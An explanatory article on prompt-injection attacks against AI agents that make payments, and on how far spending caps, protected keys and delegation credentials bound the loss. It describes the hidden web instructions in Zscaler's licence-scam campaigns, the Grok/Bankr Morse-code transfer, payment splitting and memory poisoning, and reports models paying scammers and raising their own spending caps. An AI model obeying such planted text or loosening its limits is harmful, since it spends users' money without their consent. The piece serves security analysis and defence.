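# Can spending controls contain an AI agent under prompt injection?

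## How an AI agent pays and what its controls check

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with tools, for example by searching the web, sending email or running code. Some agents now also buy goods from shops, data from online services and work from other agents, using cards, stablecoins (digital tokens whose issuers peg them to a currency such as the dollar) or account access that a user has given them. Companies that offer these agents control the payments mainly through spending limits, protected signing keys and signed permissions from the user. An attacker can plant text where the model will read it, a technique called prompt injection, and get money out with all of these controls intact. How much damage this can do depends on what each control checks a payment against.

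*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, counts a program as an autonomous financial agent if it holds assets or payment credentials, plans and executes transactions without needing human approval for each one, and deals with outside systems such as payment networks and other agents. The survey grades autonomy in four levels. A level 0 agent only advises. A level 1 agent executes types of transaction that people approved beforehand, within strict limits, and people decide the exceptions. At level 2, people review the agent's transactions periodically, and at level 3 they set goals and constraints and leave the rest to the agent. From level 2 upward, almost any kind of payment can go out before a person has looked at it.

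### One purchase from request to settlement

The owner of a small import business might ask an agent for a report on freight rates and let it spend up to $500 a day on the data it needs. An attacker could already deceive the owner at this stage, for example by publishing a ready-made prompt for others to paste in. If the request contains nothing malicious, the model then reads search results, providers' websites, price lists, reviews and perhaps messages from a seller's own agent. Strangers wrote nearly all of this material, and an attacker can use it to deceive the model itself.

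Next the model chooses a provider and writes a call to its payment tool, a short structured record that lists a payee, an amount, a currency and sometimes a memo. Part of that record usually comes from the seller. Under x402, a protocol that Coinbase started for payments inside ordinary web requests, the agent asks a server for a file, the server returns the status code 402 ("Payment Required") with machine-readable payment instructions, and the agent pays and requests the file again. The seller also sets the price and names the account on an ordinary invoice, but a bookkeeper who receives a strange invoice can ask whoever placed the order. The model has only the text it has read, so any deception from the reading step carries over into the payment record.

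The record now reaches a policy check, a fixed rule that ordinary code runs to accept or refuse the payment. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, describes a check with eight tests in a fixed order, one of which rejects any payment that would push the total over a limit. No wording can change the result of comparing two numbers, so an attacker can't persuade the code to ignore the limit, but could deceive the administrator who can raise it. The check also relies on fields that the model filled in, and a deceived model fills them in with valid values.

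If the payment passes the checks, a key signs it. The signature proves that someone with access to the key approved exactly these bytes and that nobody has altered them since, but not why they were approved. If a person has to confirm the payment on a screen before the key signs, the attacker can try to deceive that person too. A card network, bank or blockchain then settles the payment by verifying the signature or credential, checking that the money is there and moving it. Finally, the seller can also be deceived, because an honest merchant who receives a well-formed order cannot see that a third party prompted it.

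How much harm a mistake does by then depends on the payment system. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) contrasts a call to a weather service with a signed blockchain transaction. An error in the weather call does little harm, and the caller can repeat the request, but nobody can undo the transaction once the network has finalized it.

Some protocols help protect an agent's payment decision from tampering before settlement. The Machine Payments Protocol, which Stripe wrote with the payments blockchain Tempo, lets a server bind its demand for payment to a digest (a short fingerprint) of the exact request. Mao and colleagues explain that this makes it harder to reuse a valid payment credential with an altered request. It doesn't help if a prompt injection has already corrupted the model's decision.

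### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that an attacker places in what a model reads so that the model acts for the attacker. In direct injection, the attacker writes to the model himself, for instance as a customer in a shop's chat window. In indirect injection, he needs no access to the system and leaves the text in something the agent will fetch later. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who gets a recruiter's screening model to approve a CV by hiding a line in it. For agents that handle money, the sources of injected text that Mao and colleagues list are news and market feeds, token names and transaction memos on a blockchain, and messages from other agents.

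Indirect prompt injection seems to succeed more often than direct injection. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones succeeded, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The two sets of attacks differed, so the rates are only roughly comparable.

Early prompt injection attacks were bare commands. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a shift towards social engineering, which uses plausible pretexts to deceive. One attack email that outside researchers reported to the company in 2025 reads like routine office correspondence, and it worked in half of the tests. Filters that scan incoming text usually miss such messages because catching them requires detecting a lie, often without the context that would expose it. For example, a forged notice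 that a supplier has changed its bank account could misdirect a payment without containing any commands.

### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

David C explains the cause of prompt injection by comparing it with SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor types database commands into a web form. Programmers prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's input to the database separately, so that the database never executes the input. A language model has no second channel for untrusted input, so it receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the fetched web page as one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words), from which it predicts the next token.

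Developers mark the parts of a model's input with tags, such as those for system instructions, user messages and tool output, and train models to rank them. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how much influence the tags have. They wrapped identical text in different tags and trained simple classifiers, or probes, to recognize the tag from the model's internal state. Because the text was identical, the probes could learn only the effect of the tag. The researchers then put a whole conversation inside user tags. In the open model gpt-oss-20b, passages in the style of the model's own reasoning still registered as its reasoning with 85% probability, the same as under the correct tags, so style outweighed the tag. Text on a web page that sounds like the user can gain the user's authority in the same way. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak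 data, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that succeeded) rose from 2% where the probes measured the least role confusion to 70% where they measured the most.

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful practices that don't create a hard security boundary. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists separating instructions from data as an open research problem, adding "if attainable".

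Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, go further and argue that nobody can guarantee perfect prevention inside such a model. Part of their argument is a standard result about guessing. Show a guesser one internal representation and ask whether it stems from trusted or untrusted text, with both equally likely. The lowest error rate that any guesser can reach is

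$$P_e^{*} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \mathrm{TV})$$

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the two distributions of representations lie apart, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). At a distance of 0.98 the best guesser still errs once in a hundred cases. At the model's input layer the overlap is obvious, because the word "pay" gets the same vector whoever wrote it. For the deeper layers, which mix in context, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap and do not prove it. Their preprint supports "no guarantee", then, and leaves open how often a good model fails, which could be rarely. It also exempts systems in which a policy engine outside the model authorizes the use of tools.

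Good models now rarely fail. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). A single attempt on Sol worked 3.1% of the time. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Opus 5, working as a browser agent, withstood all 129 scenarios in Anthropic's own tests. But zero failures in 129 independent trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3% (at 95% confidence), and an attacker can put the same text before thousands of agents at almost no extra cost. At Sol's single-attempt rate of 3.1%, an attack on a page that 1,000 agents read would succeed against about 31 of them. OpenAI wrote in a December 2025 post,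 quoted by Fortune (2025), that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Schneier on Security agrees about the general case but welcomes the gains in specific ones.

### The confused deputy

Computer security calls a program in this position a confused deputy. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a compiler (a program that translates source code) at the timesharing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and opened the file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

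Every part had worked as its programmers intended. The compiler had two sources of authority, its own licence and that of the user who ran it, and Hardy blames the fault on its inability to keep them apart. His remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The user would give the compiler a token for the debugging output, and a user without a token for the billing file could not make the compiler write to it.

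An agent with payment authority, the power to make a payment happen, resembles that compiler because its authority comes from the user while the payee's name comes from a web page. David C thinks the agent's case is worse, since programmers can mitigate the classical flaw, whereas a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy". He advises designers to consider the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. With a payment tool, the attacker could make any payment the controls allow.

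### Three controls

A spending limit caps what the agent may pay per transaction or per period, and code outside the model enforces it. Products differ in who sets the limit and how high it starts. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), a paper on payments between agents, recommends placing such limits as close as possible to the wallet (the account or software that holds the agent's funds), together with time windows and lists of approved payees. According to the paper, code can check whether a payee is on the list, but judging whether the payee is appropriate for the task takes interpretation. For that judgement, the paper relies on confidence bands, anomaly thresholds and escalation to a person.

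A hardware-secured key is a signing key kept in a secure chip or enclave, from which nobody can copy it. A valid signature shows which key approved a payment. Algithami calls blockchain authorization a bearer asset because whoever can sign controls the funds. Mao and colleagues warn that injected text can lead an agent to reveal or misuse its credentials. The hardware prevents the agent from revealing the key, since a model cannot disclose a key it cannot read. The agent can still misuse the key, because a chip that only signs will sign whatever the authorized software submits.

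A delegation credential, which agent payment protocols call a mandate, is a signed statement that an agent may act for a person within stated bounds. The seller or the payment provider verifies the signature and the bounds, which establishes who delegated. Mao and colleagues favour narrow credentials for a single task over standing access to a wallet or account. Narrow credentials help, but a user who signs before the agent starts work does so before the agent has read the attacker's text.

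Suppose a seller's page misleads the importer's agent into paying $180 for worthless data. The amount is under the limit, the payment is signed with the right key, and the delegation is genuine. The controls don't check whether the importer wanted this payment, because that depends on her purpose and the accuracy of the page, and the record they compare has no field for either.

### Containment and the worst loss

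Controls contain an agent if the loss stays under a known bound whatever the model reads. Call all the payments that the controls would accept the permitted set, and set beside it the payments that the user wants, normally a much smaller set. The worst loss is the largest value that the agent can pay inside the first set and outside the second before someone stops it:

$$L = \max_{s\ \text{permitted}} \ \sum_{p \in s,\ p \notin W} v(p)$$

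Here *s* is any series of payments that the controls would accept in that time, *W* is the set of wanted payments, and *v(p)* is the value of payment *p*. With a cap of $500 a day and three days until detection, the worst loss is $1,500, the daily cap multiplied by the number of days. A cap per transaction, with no cap per period, does not usefully limit the loss, because an agent could make thirty payments of $50, also totaling $1,500, in a minute and then continue making payments.

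The amount an agent can spend under a daily limit also depends on how the system defines a day. If the counter resets at midnight, the agent can spend $1,000 in four minutes by paying $500 at 23:58 and $500 at 00:02. For the same reason, 72 hours that begin at noon span four calendar dates, which raises the three-day figure to $2,000. A rolling window prevents this by counting spending over the preceding 24 hours.

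An allowlist is a fixed list of payees or contracts that the controls let the agent pay. It limits who can receive the money but not how much the agent can send. Even with a single approved payee, the agent can still send that payee $500 a day for nothing, so the user's worst loss is still $1,500. An attacker gains from this only if he is on the list or has some claim on a payee who is, for example as a seller on an approved marketplace, so a short list removes much of the motive. Having several policies can increase the worst loss. In *AESP*, a payment goes through if any one of the agent's policies permits it. If each policy keeps its own count, adding an emergency allowance of $1,000 a day to the ordinary $500 triples the worst loss.

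*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) illustrates the difference between permitted and wanted payments. The benchmark replays 4,371 attacks that people wrote for a prize contest against a payment agent in a simulated bank. Uchibeke works for APort Technologies, which makes the policy check being tested. In one configuration, the rules allowed only one payee, capped payments at $1,000 and required audit codes. Under these rules, 809 of 1,293 attack prompts (62.6%) led all fourteen models to request a payment, and each time the money went to the approved payee. Uchibeke does not count these as successful attacks, since the rules authorized documented transfers to that payee, but does not call them legitimate either. The logs establish that the payments were permitted, but nobody can check whether they were wanted, because the simulated bank has no account holder to ask.

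For a fixed monthly bill, a rule can permit exactly the wanted payments and nothing else. The importer, though, uses an agent because she does not know in advance which data she needs or who sells it, so she cannot write a rule that exact. Some unwanted payments therefore remain possible wherever a program does the choosing. A tighter spending limit reduces how much money they can take, while a more robust model makes them less frequent. OpenAI compares the agent to a customer-service clerk who can issue refunds. The company expects some customers to fool the clerk, and it has software limit the refunds.

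### The attacker

The attacker controls some of the text the agent reads, which may be a web page, a product listing, a review, an email or a message from another agent. He can try as often as he likes, and may also run a shop with an ordinary merchant account. OpenAI describes such attacks in terms of a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Here, the planted text is the source and the payment tool is the sink.

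The attacker holds none of the keys, cannot change the limits or policy rules, and has no access to the payment system, which works as designed. His text can outlast the session in which the agent first read it, because many agents store notes for later use. Mao and colleagues describe attacks that corrupt this memory and shift an agent's behaviour gradually, which can delay detection and increase the loss. The attacker's powers include making a price feed return false figures, because this only supplies text, but not making a tool execute a different transaction from the one the agent requested, because this would give him control of part of the payment system.

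## Payment scams priced below the spending limit

Attackers have already tried to get AI agents to make small payments. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published in mid-2026 by the security company Zscaler's ThreatLabz team, describes two campaigns that hid instructions for agents in web pages. One tried to sell a worthless software licence for $3, far less than the $500 a day that the importer allows her agent to spend. The other promoted an imitation of DeBank, a site for tracking cryptocurrency holdings.

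### The licence scam

The scam catches agents looking for a Python library called requests-secure-v2. The attacker filled a fake documentation page with keywords to rank high in search results, and put the payment demand in two places that a human visitor doesn't see. One is a block of JSON-LD, a metadata format that websites use to describe themselves to search engines. There the attacker lists the licence as a product, claims that buying it resolves an error, and links to a checkout page at the payment company Stripe. The other is text that the page's styling moves off the screen but that a program can still read in the page's source. The page also contains code that sends about 0.0012 ETH (ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) to the attacker's wallet and then generates a fake key, so the purchase appears to have worked.

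A missing licence is a believable reason for a program to fail, so an agent that buys one can still seem to be doing its job. The page shows human visitors the same payment options, so the attacker was targeting people too. Zscaler linked the attacker to ten GitHub repositories that lead to similar sites. According to SC Media, those sites ask for small payments on pretexts such as settling copyright disputes or downloading market analyses.

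To see whether agents would pay, Zscaler built one with a browser and a payment tool and told it to help developers and choose its own tools. Zscaler then ran the agent with 26 language models in a sandbox with no real money. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash paid, as did Meta's Llama 3.2 90B Vision Instruct and Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. These four are 15% of the models tested, but that figure is not an attack success rate, because a model that paid in the test may not pay every time. Zscaler set no spending limit so that it could measure the greatest possible exposure. A limit would probably have changed little, since a $3 payment passes any cap that lets an agent buy software.

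Amit Banker, a research director at Zscaler, told SC Media that his team suspects the attacker chose prices of $1 to $5 to stay within agents' usual limits and avoid fraud alerts. This is plausible but unproven. The attacker charges people the same price, and a person might also pay $3 without much thought.

The fake DeBank site contains no payment request, but its hidden text claims the site is genuine and instructs models to rank it first. Zscaler removed the payment tool and asked the models which sites they trusted for DeBank. No model accepted the fake when Zscaler also supplied the real site. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it was supplied alongside other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only page supplied.

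A mistake of this kind can cost far more than $3 if the user acts on it. Exame's *ChatGPT recomenda site falso de criptomoedas* (2026) describes a man who asked ChatGPT where to exchange a token, followed a link to a fake site and gave it unlimited permission to spend from his wallet. He put his loss at about $2.1 million. The link may have had nothing to do with prompt injection. Even if it did, no limit on an agent's spending could have protected him, because he signed with his own wallet.

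### Whether anyone lost money

Zscaler names no victim of the licence scam. The attacker's Ethereum wallet had received payments, but for larger amounts, and Zscaler thinks he may have used the address in earlier attacks. SC Media reports that none of the payments matched the 0.0012 ETH price on the page. The wallet's records don't rule out victims, because a card payment through the Stripe link would not appear there and the related sites may use other wallets.

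The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), a 3 July entry in its AI incident monitor, attributes "financial losses" to the two campaigns and classes the harm as having already happened. But the entry gives no amount and relies on Zscaler's findings, and the OECD labels the text as AI-generated and not its official view. The headline of SecurityWeek's *Prompt Injection Attacks Trick AI Agents Into Making Crypto Payments* also suggests real payments, but the article describes only payments made in the sandbox. The evidence therefore points to a real attempt at fraud but doesn't confirm any loss.

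### How Circle's limits work

Circle, whose affiliates issue the dollar stablecoin USDC, sells a wallet for agents and publishes its rules in unusual detail. When the wallet launched in May 2026, Circle (2026) said that the wallet layer checks each transaction against the user's policies before executing it. The agent submits payments through a command-line tool, and Circle rejects any that break a rule.

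Circle lets the user set caps per transaction, day, week and month. A user who sets none gets a default cap of 100 USDC a month. According to Circle's *command reference*, the caps use rolling windows, so an agent can't spend one day's limit just before midnight and another just after. PolicyLayer, a vendor of similar controls, documents a daily limit that resets at midnight.

The caps apply to USDC and the euro stablecoin EURC on the main networks of Ethereum-compatible blockchains. A global limit covers all these networks together. The user can also set a limit for a single network, and the stricter of the two limits then applies there.

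Separate address rules let the user allow or block particular recipients and smart contracts (programs on a blockchain that the wallet can call). She has to set these rules on each network. Circle recommends a global cap plus a list of approved contracts, but the contract list doesn't restrict a plain transfer of USDC. With the recommended setup alone, an agent could still send $3 to the licence seller, a payment that only a recipient list would stop.

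Circle's wallet can hold ether and other tokens, but Circle publishes caps only for USDC and EURC. The 0.0012 ETH that the scam demands therefore seems to fall outside the caps if the wallet already holds ether. If the agent first has to swap USDC for ether, the swap uses up part of its allowance. human.tech's *Policy Controls* describes a wallet that instead counts the dollar value of all transactions towards one daily limit and asks the user to approve anything above it.

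Circle has been closing such gaps. Its October 2026 documentation described caps that covered only USDC transfers and applied to each network separately. By December the caps also covered EURC and token approvals, which permit someone else to withdraw tokens later. Circle's *agent-wallet-policy* (2026), a set of instructions for agents that help users with these settings, tells agents not to claim that the caps cover approvals unless they can confirm that this change is live.

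None of this applies to a wallet that the user imports with her own private key, because such wallets bypass Circle's policies. The caps also protect her only while the agent can't raise them. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports that nine of ten models raised spending caps in a test when they could read the confirmation codes in the user's email.

### What fits under a working cap

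Suppose every cap works as documented and the importer uses the example values in Circle's October documentation: 100 USDC per transaction, 500 a day, 2,000 a week and 5,000 a month. An injected instruction stays in her agent's memory and makes it pay a stranger 100 USDC five times a day. The agent reaches the weekly cap on day 4. On day 8 the earliest payments drop out of the seven-day window and it can pay again. The total reaches 4,000 USDC on day 11 and the monthly cap of 5,000 on day 16. With only the daily cap, she could have lost 15,000 USDC in thirty days. The longer caps cut that loss by two thirds and give her more time to notice, but the wallet still accepts all fifty payments as valid.

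*SoK: Blockchain Agent-to-Agent Payments* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how agents pay one another, treats this as a general weakness of delegated spending. Because authorization checks each transaction individually, a series of valid payments can exceed what the user meant to spend through repetition, splitting into smaller sums, or timing. Colluding agents can also divide the payments among themselves so that each agent complies with its own rules. The survey overstates the point when it claims that policies miss cumulative spending, since rolling caps count it and the survey itself lists cumulative bounds among existing policies. A cumulative cap blocks split payments once total spending reaches the cap, but below that total it doesn't separate the attacker's purchases from those the user budgeted for.

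*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) tests fragmentation, in which the researchers tell an agent to split one large violation into a series of harmless-looking steps. The code has to keep a running total to catch this.

That total must also include every other account the agent can pay from. Circle allows each user up to five agent wallets and applies limits per wallet, so five funded wallets with separate default caps would expose 500 USDC a month. A manipulated agent gains nothing by opening another wallet and moving USDC into it, because the transfer counts against the first wallet's cap. Limits are harder to coordinate across separate providers. *Token Budgets* (2026), a catalogue of 63 cases in which agents overspent their language-model budgets, rates a provider's own cap as stronger than one in the customer's software, but notes that it cannot limit spending across several providers.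 If the importer gives her agent a card with a $500 daily limit in addition to the wallet, she could lose up to $1,000 a day.

The same problem arises when an agent hands work to other agents. *Concordat* (2026), a software library for building agents, deducts a sub-agent's allowance from its parent's so the two cannot both spend the same money. An early version accepted negative amounts, so giving a sub-agent an allowance of minus $100 would have raised the parent's by $100. The developers fixed this in the next version.

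Even a perfectly enforced spending limit doesn't control which payments use it up. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses an agent that may send one message per run. In one example, an injected instruction makes the agent send the attacker a secret code first, and the budget then blocks the message that the user wanted. In another, the agent sends the planned message before it reads any untrusted text, so every injected message fails. The importer could likewise have the agent pay her regular bills before it browses, with a budget that covers only those bills, but she can't do this for data that the agent has yet to find.

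### One attacker and many users

A spending limit protects one user, while the attacker can collect from everyone whose agent reads his page. If *N* agents read it, a share *q* of them obey, and each makes *k* payments of price *c* under a cap *C*, his revenue is at most

$$R = N\,q\,\min(kc,\ C)$$

Each user sets *C* for her own agent and can lower *q* by choosing a more robust model, but no user controls *N*. The table shows the results for one month. For the middle column, we assume that 10,000 agents are spread evenly over Zscaler's 26 models and that the four models that paid always pay, which gives 1,538 victims. Real agents are not spread evenly, so the column shows the scale and is not a forecast.

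| Payments by each manipulated agent | One agent | 1,538 of 10,000 agents | All 10,000 agents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One payment of $3 | $3 | $4,614 | $30,000 |
| 33 payments of $3, under a cap of $100 a month | $99 | $152,262 | $990,000 |
| 50 payments of $100, under a cap of $5,000 a month | $5,000 | $7,690,000 | $50,000,000 |

In the top row, no user comes near a limit, and few people would bother to dispute a $3 charge. Each user's log contains only one cheap licence purchase. Only the companies that process payments for many users can see thousands of agents paying the same new seller. The spending policies Circle offers users apply to one wallet at a time, but Circle already screens all transfers for sanctions and could, at the same point, add up what a new payee collects from all agent wallets. An attacker could respond to a limit on what each payee can collect by spreading the money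 over many addresses.

### Bounding the loss and slowing it down

Individual users still have strong reason to set limits. If a user keeps $20,000 in an uncapped wallet, a single injected payment could take all of it. Under Circle's default cap, she could lose at most 100 USDC a month, or 0.5% of that sum, in the currencies the cap covers. Limits also make attacks harder to run, because an attacker who can take only $100 from each victim needs many victims. To reach them, he has to publish pages that rank well in search results, where researchers can also find them.

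Users have to set limits high enough to cover their largest legitimate need. If the importer needs $500 of data on a busy day, $500 is at risk even on days when she needs none. She bears that risk herself, because Circle holds users solely responsible for how they use its tools.

Zhang and colleagues suggest considering how much an agent has spent, how often, and with whom, so that the system could tighten the limits when the pattern changes. This might catch an agent that suddenly pays a stranger 100 USDC five times a day, but probably not one that buys a single $3 licence.

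A limit per payee restricts what any one recipient can collect. If the importer allowed $20 a month per payee, the licence seller could collect only that much from her through one address. However, a new blockchain address costs him almost nothing, and with five of them he could collect $100 a month. The limit works better for card payments, because a seller usually has to pass identity checks to open a merchant account.

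Delaying the first payment to each new payee would address the licence scam more directly, because the seller is new to almost every agent that finds him. The wallet could hold the $3 for a day and notify the user, who could cancel it. A rule that delayed only large payments would let the $3 through. But delaying first payments would also hold up honest sellers. An agent that buys a file through x402 expects to receive it within the same web exchange, so a day's wait would make the protocol useless for new sellers. The user would also have to recognise the fraud from a notice about a $3 developer licence. If she let one payment through, the seller would no longer be new, and later payments to him would not be delayed.

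A prepaid balance limits losses more tightly than the other options. The user sets aside a sum, and the agent can't spend more because it can't access the rest of her money. Circle's guide to its service for very small payments starts with a deposit of 5 USDC, and the agent's purchases settle against that deposit. An agent with access to nothing else could lose 5 USDC in total. Ten thousand such agents could lose $50,000, compared with $1 million a month under the default cap.

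The prepaid balance no longer limits losses if the agent can refill it. Circle's command-line tool includes a command that deposits more USDC from the wallet, so an agent that controls both the wallet and the balance can lose as much as the wallet's cap allows. *Agent Configuration*, a documentation page for another agent payment service, describes an automatic top-up from the user's main account up to a daily limit, which turns the prepaid balance back into a daily cap. The importer would do better to keep the agent from accessing the main account and refill the balance herself, after checking what the agent bought with the last deposit.

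## The Grok and Bankr transfers of May 2026

On 4 May 2026, an attacker got Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to write an X post that Bankr, an AI trading service, treated as a payment order. Bankr then sent the attacker cryptocurrency worth about $174,000 in a single transfer from a wallet belonging to Grok's X account. On 19 May, Bankr announced that an attacker had gained access to 14 of its wallets. Press reports blamed Grok's connection to Bankr for this too, but the evidence is much weaker than for the 4 May transfer.

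### How Grok came to own a wallet

Bankr's users trade and send tokens by writing ordinary sentences to a bot, including in public posts on X. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with the bot, which is how Grok's account got one.

In March 2025, according to ForkLog's *Bankr Developers Disable Token Creation for Grok*, an X user asked Grok to name a new token, and Grok proposed DebtReliefBot (DRB). Bankr launched it, and Grok's wallet earned trading fees as the token's creator. More tokens followed. CoinGlass' *Bankrbot ends Grok's unintentional token creation spree by disabling interactions on X* put the wallet's fee income at over half a million dollars.

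According to Bankless, on the day DRB launched, a user prompted Grok to hand over about 4 ETH of these fees. Bankr then made its bot ignore Grok. Bankr's founder, who goes by Deployer, explained that Grok "was not built to responsibly manage its own wallet". Bankr therefore knew about the weakness and had a defence against it fourteen months before the theft.

### The transfer of 4 May

Before the theft, Grok's wallet held a Bankr Club membership NFT, a unique token that can be transferred between wallets. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that the attacker sent the NFT as a gift and that it activated the agent's full transfer capabilities. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026) agrees that the NFT expanded the wallet's transfer privileges, but says the attacker found it in the wallet and doesn't mention a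 gift.

The attacker then posted a message in Morse code on X. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*, he asked Grok to translate the message and pass it on. Grok replied publicly in plain English, tagging Bankr's bot with a request to send the tokens. The bot sent 3 billion DRB to the attacker's address on the Base blockchain. The attacker moved the tokens to a second wallet and sold them, and his X profile disappeared within minutes. He had deleted the Morse code post before CryptoSlate could examine it, so its exact form is uncertain.

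Anyone can check the number of tokens on the blockchain, but estimates of their value differ. BeInCrypto puts it near $174,000 and the AI Incident Database at about $200,000, while the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) gives $150,000 to $200,000.

Deployer said the attacker had returned 80% of the funds. The security firm SlowMist put the share at 80 to 88%, according to CryptoRank's *SlowMist Reports $174K AI Agent Exploit on Base Chain*, and described the rest as an unofficial bug bounty. By those figures, the attacker kept between $21,000 and $35,000. The DRB Task Force, which speaks for holders of the token, calls the case outright theft and says he offered the 80% only after the community had obtained his personal details. If so, he returned the money because he had failed to stay anonymous, not because of any control on the wallet.

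### What Bankr checked

Bankr treated a post from an X account as an order from the owner of that account's wallet. In a statement quoted by BeInCrypto, the company wrote that "whoever controls that account controls the wallet". This is a reasonable test for a person's account, and about as secure as the account's login. But Grok's account replies to strangers, so anyone who can get Grok to repeat their words can post a payment order from it.

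The attacker needed only a translation from Grok, which is ordinary work for a chatbot. He didn't have to convince Grok that a payment was a good idea, and the translation became dangerous only when Bankr's bot read it. This is Hardy's confused deputy problem spread over two programs, because Bankr had no means of telling that a stranger had supplied the words that carried the authority of Grok's account.

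CryptoSlate reports no theft of a private key. Bankr says it doesn't hold the keys to these wallets, but its service could still get a valid transfer signed once the bot had accepted a post, so stronger key protection would have made no difference.

### Why the limits did not apply

Bankr's earlier block on Grok would have stopped the transfer, but Deployer said that his team failed to carry it over when they rewrote the agent. Bankr has since added a stricter block, which protects Grok's wallet. It won't protect the wallet of another X account run by a language model unless Bankr knows about that account and blocks it too.

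Other controls applied to API keys, the credentials that let a customer's own software connect to Bankr. According to Bankr's documentation from April 2026, customers could restrict each key to certain internet addresses, but by default a key worked from any address. CryptoSlate also lists a read-only mode and recipient allowlists. The attacker's order arrived through a post on X, so restrictions on API keys did not apply to it.

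Account owners can also tell Bankr to ignore orders in X replies. CryptoSlate describes this setting as already available at the time of the theft, but BeInCrypto says Bankr introduced it afterwards. Owners have to switch it on, so even if it was available, it was probably off for Grok's wallet, which xAI had not asked for and nobody there administered.

By August 2026, Bankr's *Protecting Your Account* listed wallet limits that apply however an order arrives. The defaults are $500 per transaction and $500 in any 24 hours, which would do almost nothing about a $3 licence. Bankr may have added these limits after the thefts. If they had been in force on 4 May and had counted DRB at its market price, Bankr would have rejected the transfer and prevented nearly all of the loss. An attacker taking $500 a day would have needed 350 days to remove the same sum.

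### Permissions that a stranger can change

It is unclear exactly what the membership NFT did. *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok's Wallet* (John) says that Grok's wallet could make only limited transfers before it received the NFT. *How Grok got prompt-injected* (Rivera Campos, 2026) claims that the NFT let the wallet bypass Bankr's standard transfer limits. Bankr's April documentation lists a higher message limit for members, 1,000 a day instead of 100. That alone would not allow a large transfer, so the reports either describe a benefit that Bankr documented elsewhere or overstate the NFT's role.

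If the gift did unlock transfers, Bankr had a flaw that would matter even without a language model. People can normally send a token to a blockchain address without asking its owner, so a service that bases a wallet's permissions on the tokens it holds lets strangers change those permissions. The usual calculation of the worst loss assumes that an attacker can't change the limits. Here the owner would have to use the loosest limits that a stranger could set by sending her a token. If a membership lifts a $500 cap, an attacker willing to pay for a membership can remove the cap by sending her one.

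A service can fix this by changing permissions only after the owner accepts the membership in her account settings. A delay also helps. Bankr's current list of permitted recipients has a cooldown period, which should give an owner time to notice an address she didn't add.

### The 14 wallets

On 19 May, Bankr wrote on X that an attacker had accessed 14 wallets. Bankr halted swaps, transfers and token launches and promised to reimburse all losses. The Merkle (2026) estimates the losses at $170,000 or more and notes that Bankr had given no date for repayment. Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) says that nobody had confirmed a total. It reports losses of up to $150,000 from one wallet, and $440,000 in three addresses that Yu Xian of SlowMist linked to the attacker. Some of the $440,000 may have come from elsewhere.

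Both outlets cite Yu Xian for the cause of the transfers, an attack on the trust between Grok and Bankr's bot. But his post, which The Merkle reproduces, attributes that explanation to a reply from the bot's account. That account publishes both Bankr's announcements and the bot's automatic answers, so the explanation may be a statement from the company or text that a language model generated without evidence.

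Other details point to stolen keys. Austen Allred, an entrepreneur who lost ether, said he saw no sign that anyone else had logged into his Bankr account. Bitcoinist took this to suggest that the attacker had obtained the private keys some other way. Bankr told victims to abandon the affected wallets, create new ones on a clean device and check their computers for malware, which is the usual advice after a key theft but would be an odd response to a misleading post on X. The mechanism of 4 May also doesn't explain how an attacker reached other people's money, because a post by Grok should control only Grok's wallet. The attacker would have needed another flaw that let Grok's posts count as instructions from 14 other owners. Without a published investigation from Bankr, the case is poor evidence about prompt injection.

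### False memories in ElizaOS

Bankr's bot acted on a post within moments. An attacker can also plant text in an agent's memory that takes effect later, when somebody makes a payment. Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, tested this on ElizaOS, an open-source framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. In ElizaOS, plugins hold the private keys and the model only sends them instructions. They found that this separation kept the keys secret, but the model could still call a plugin at the wrong time.

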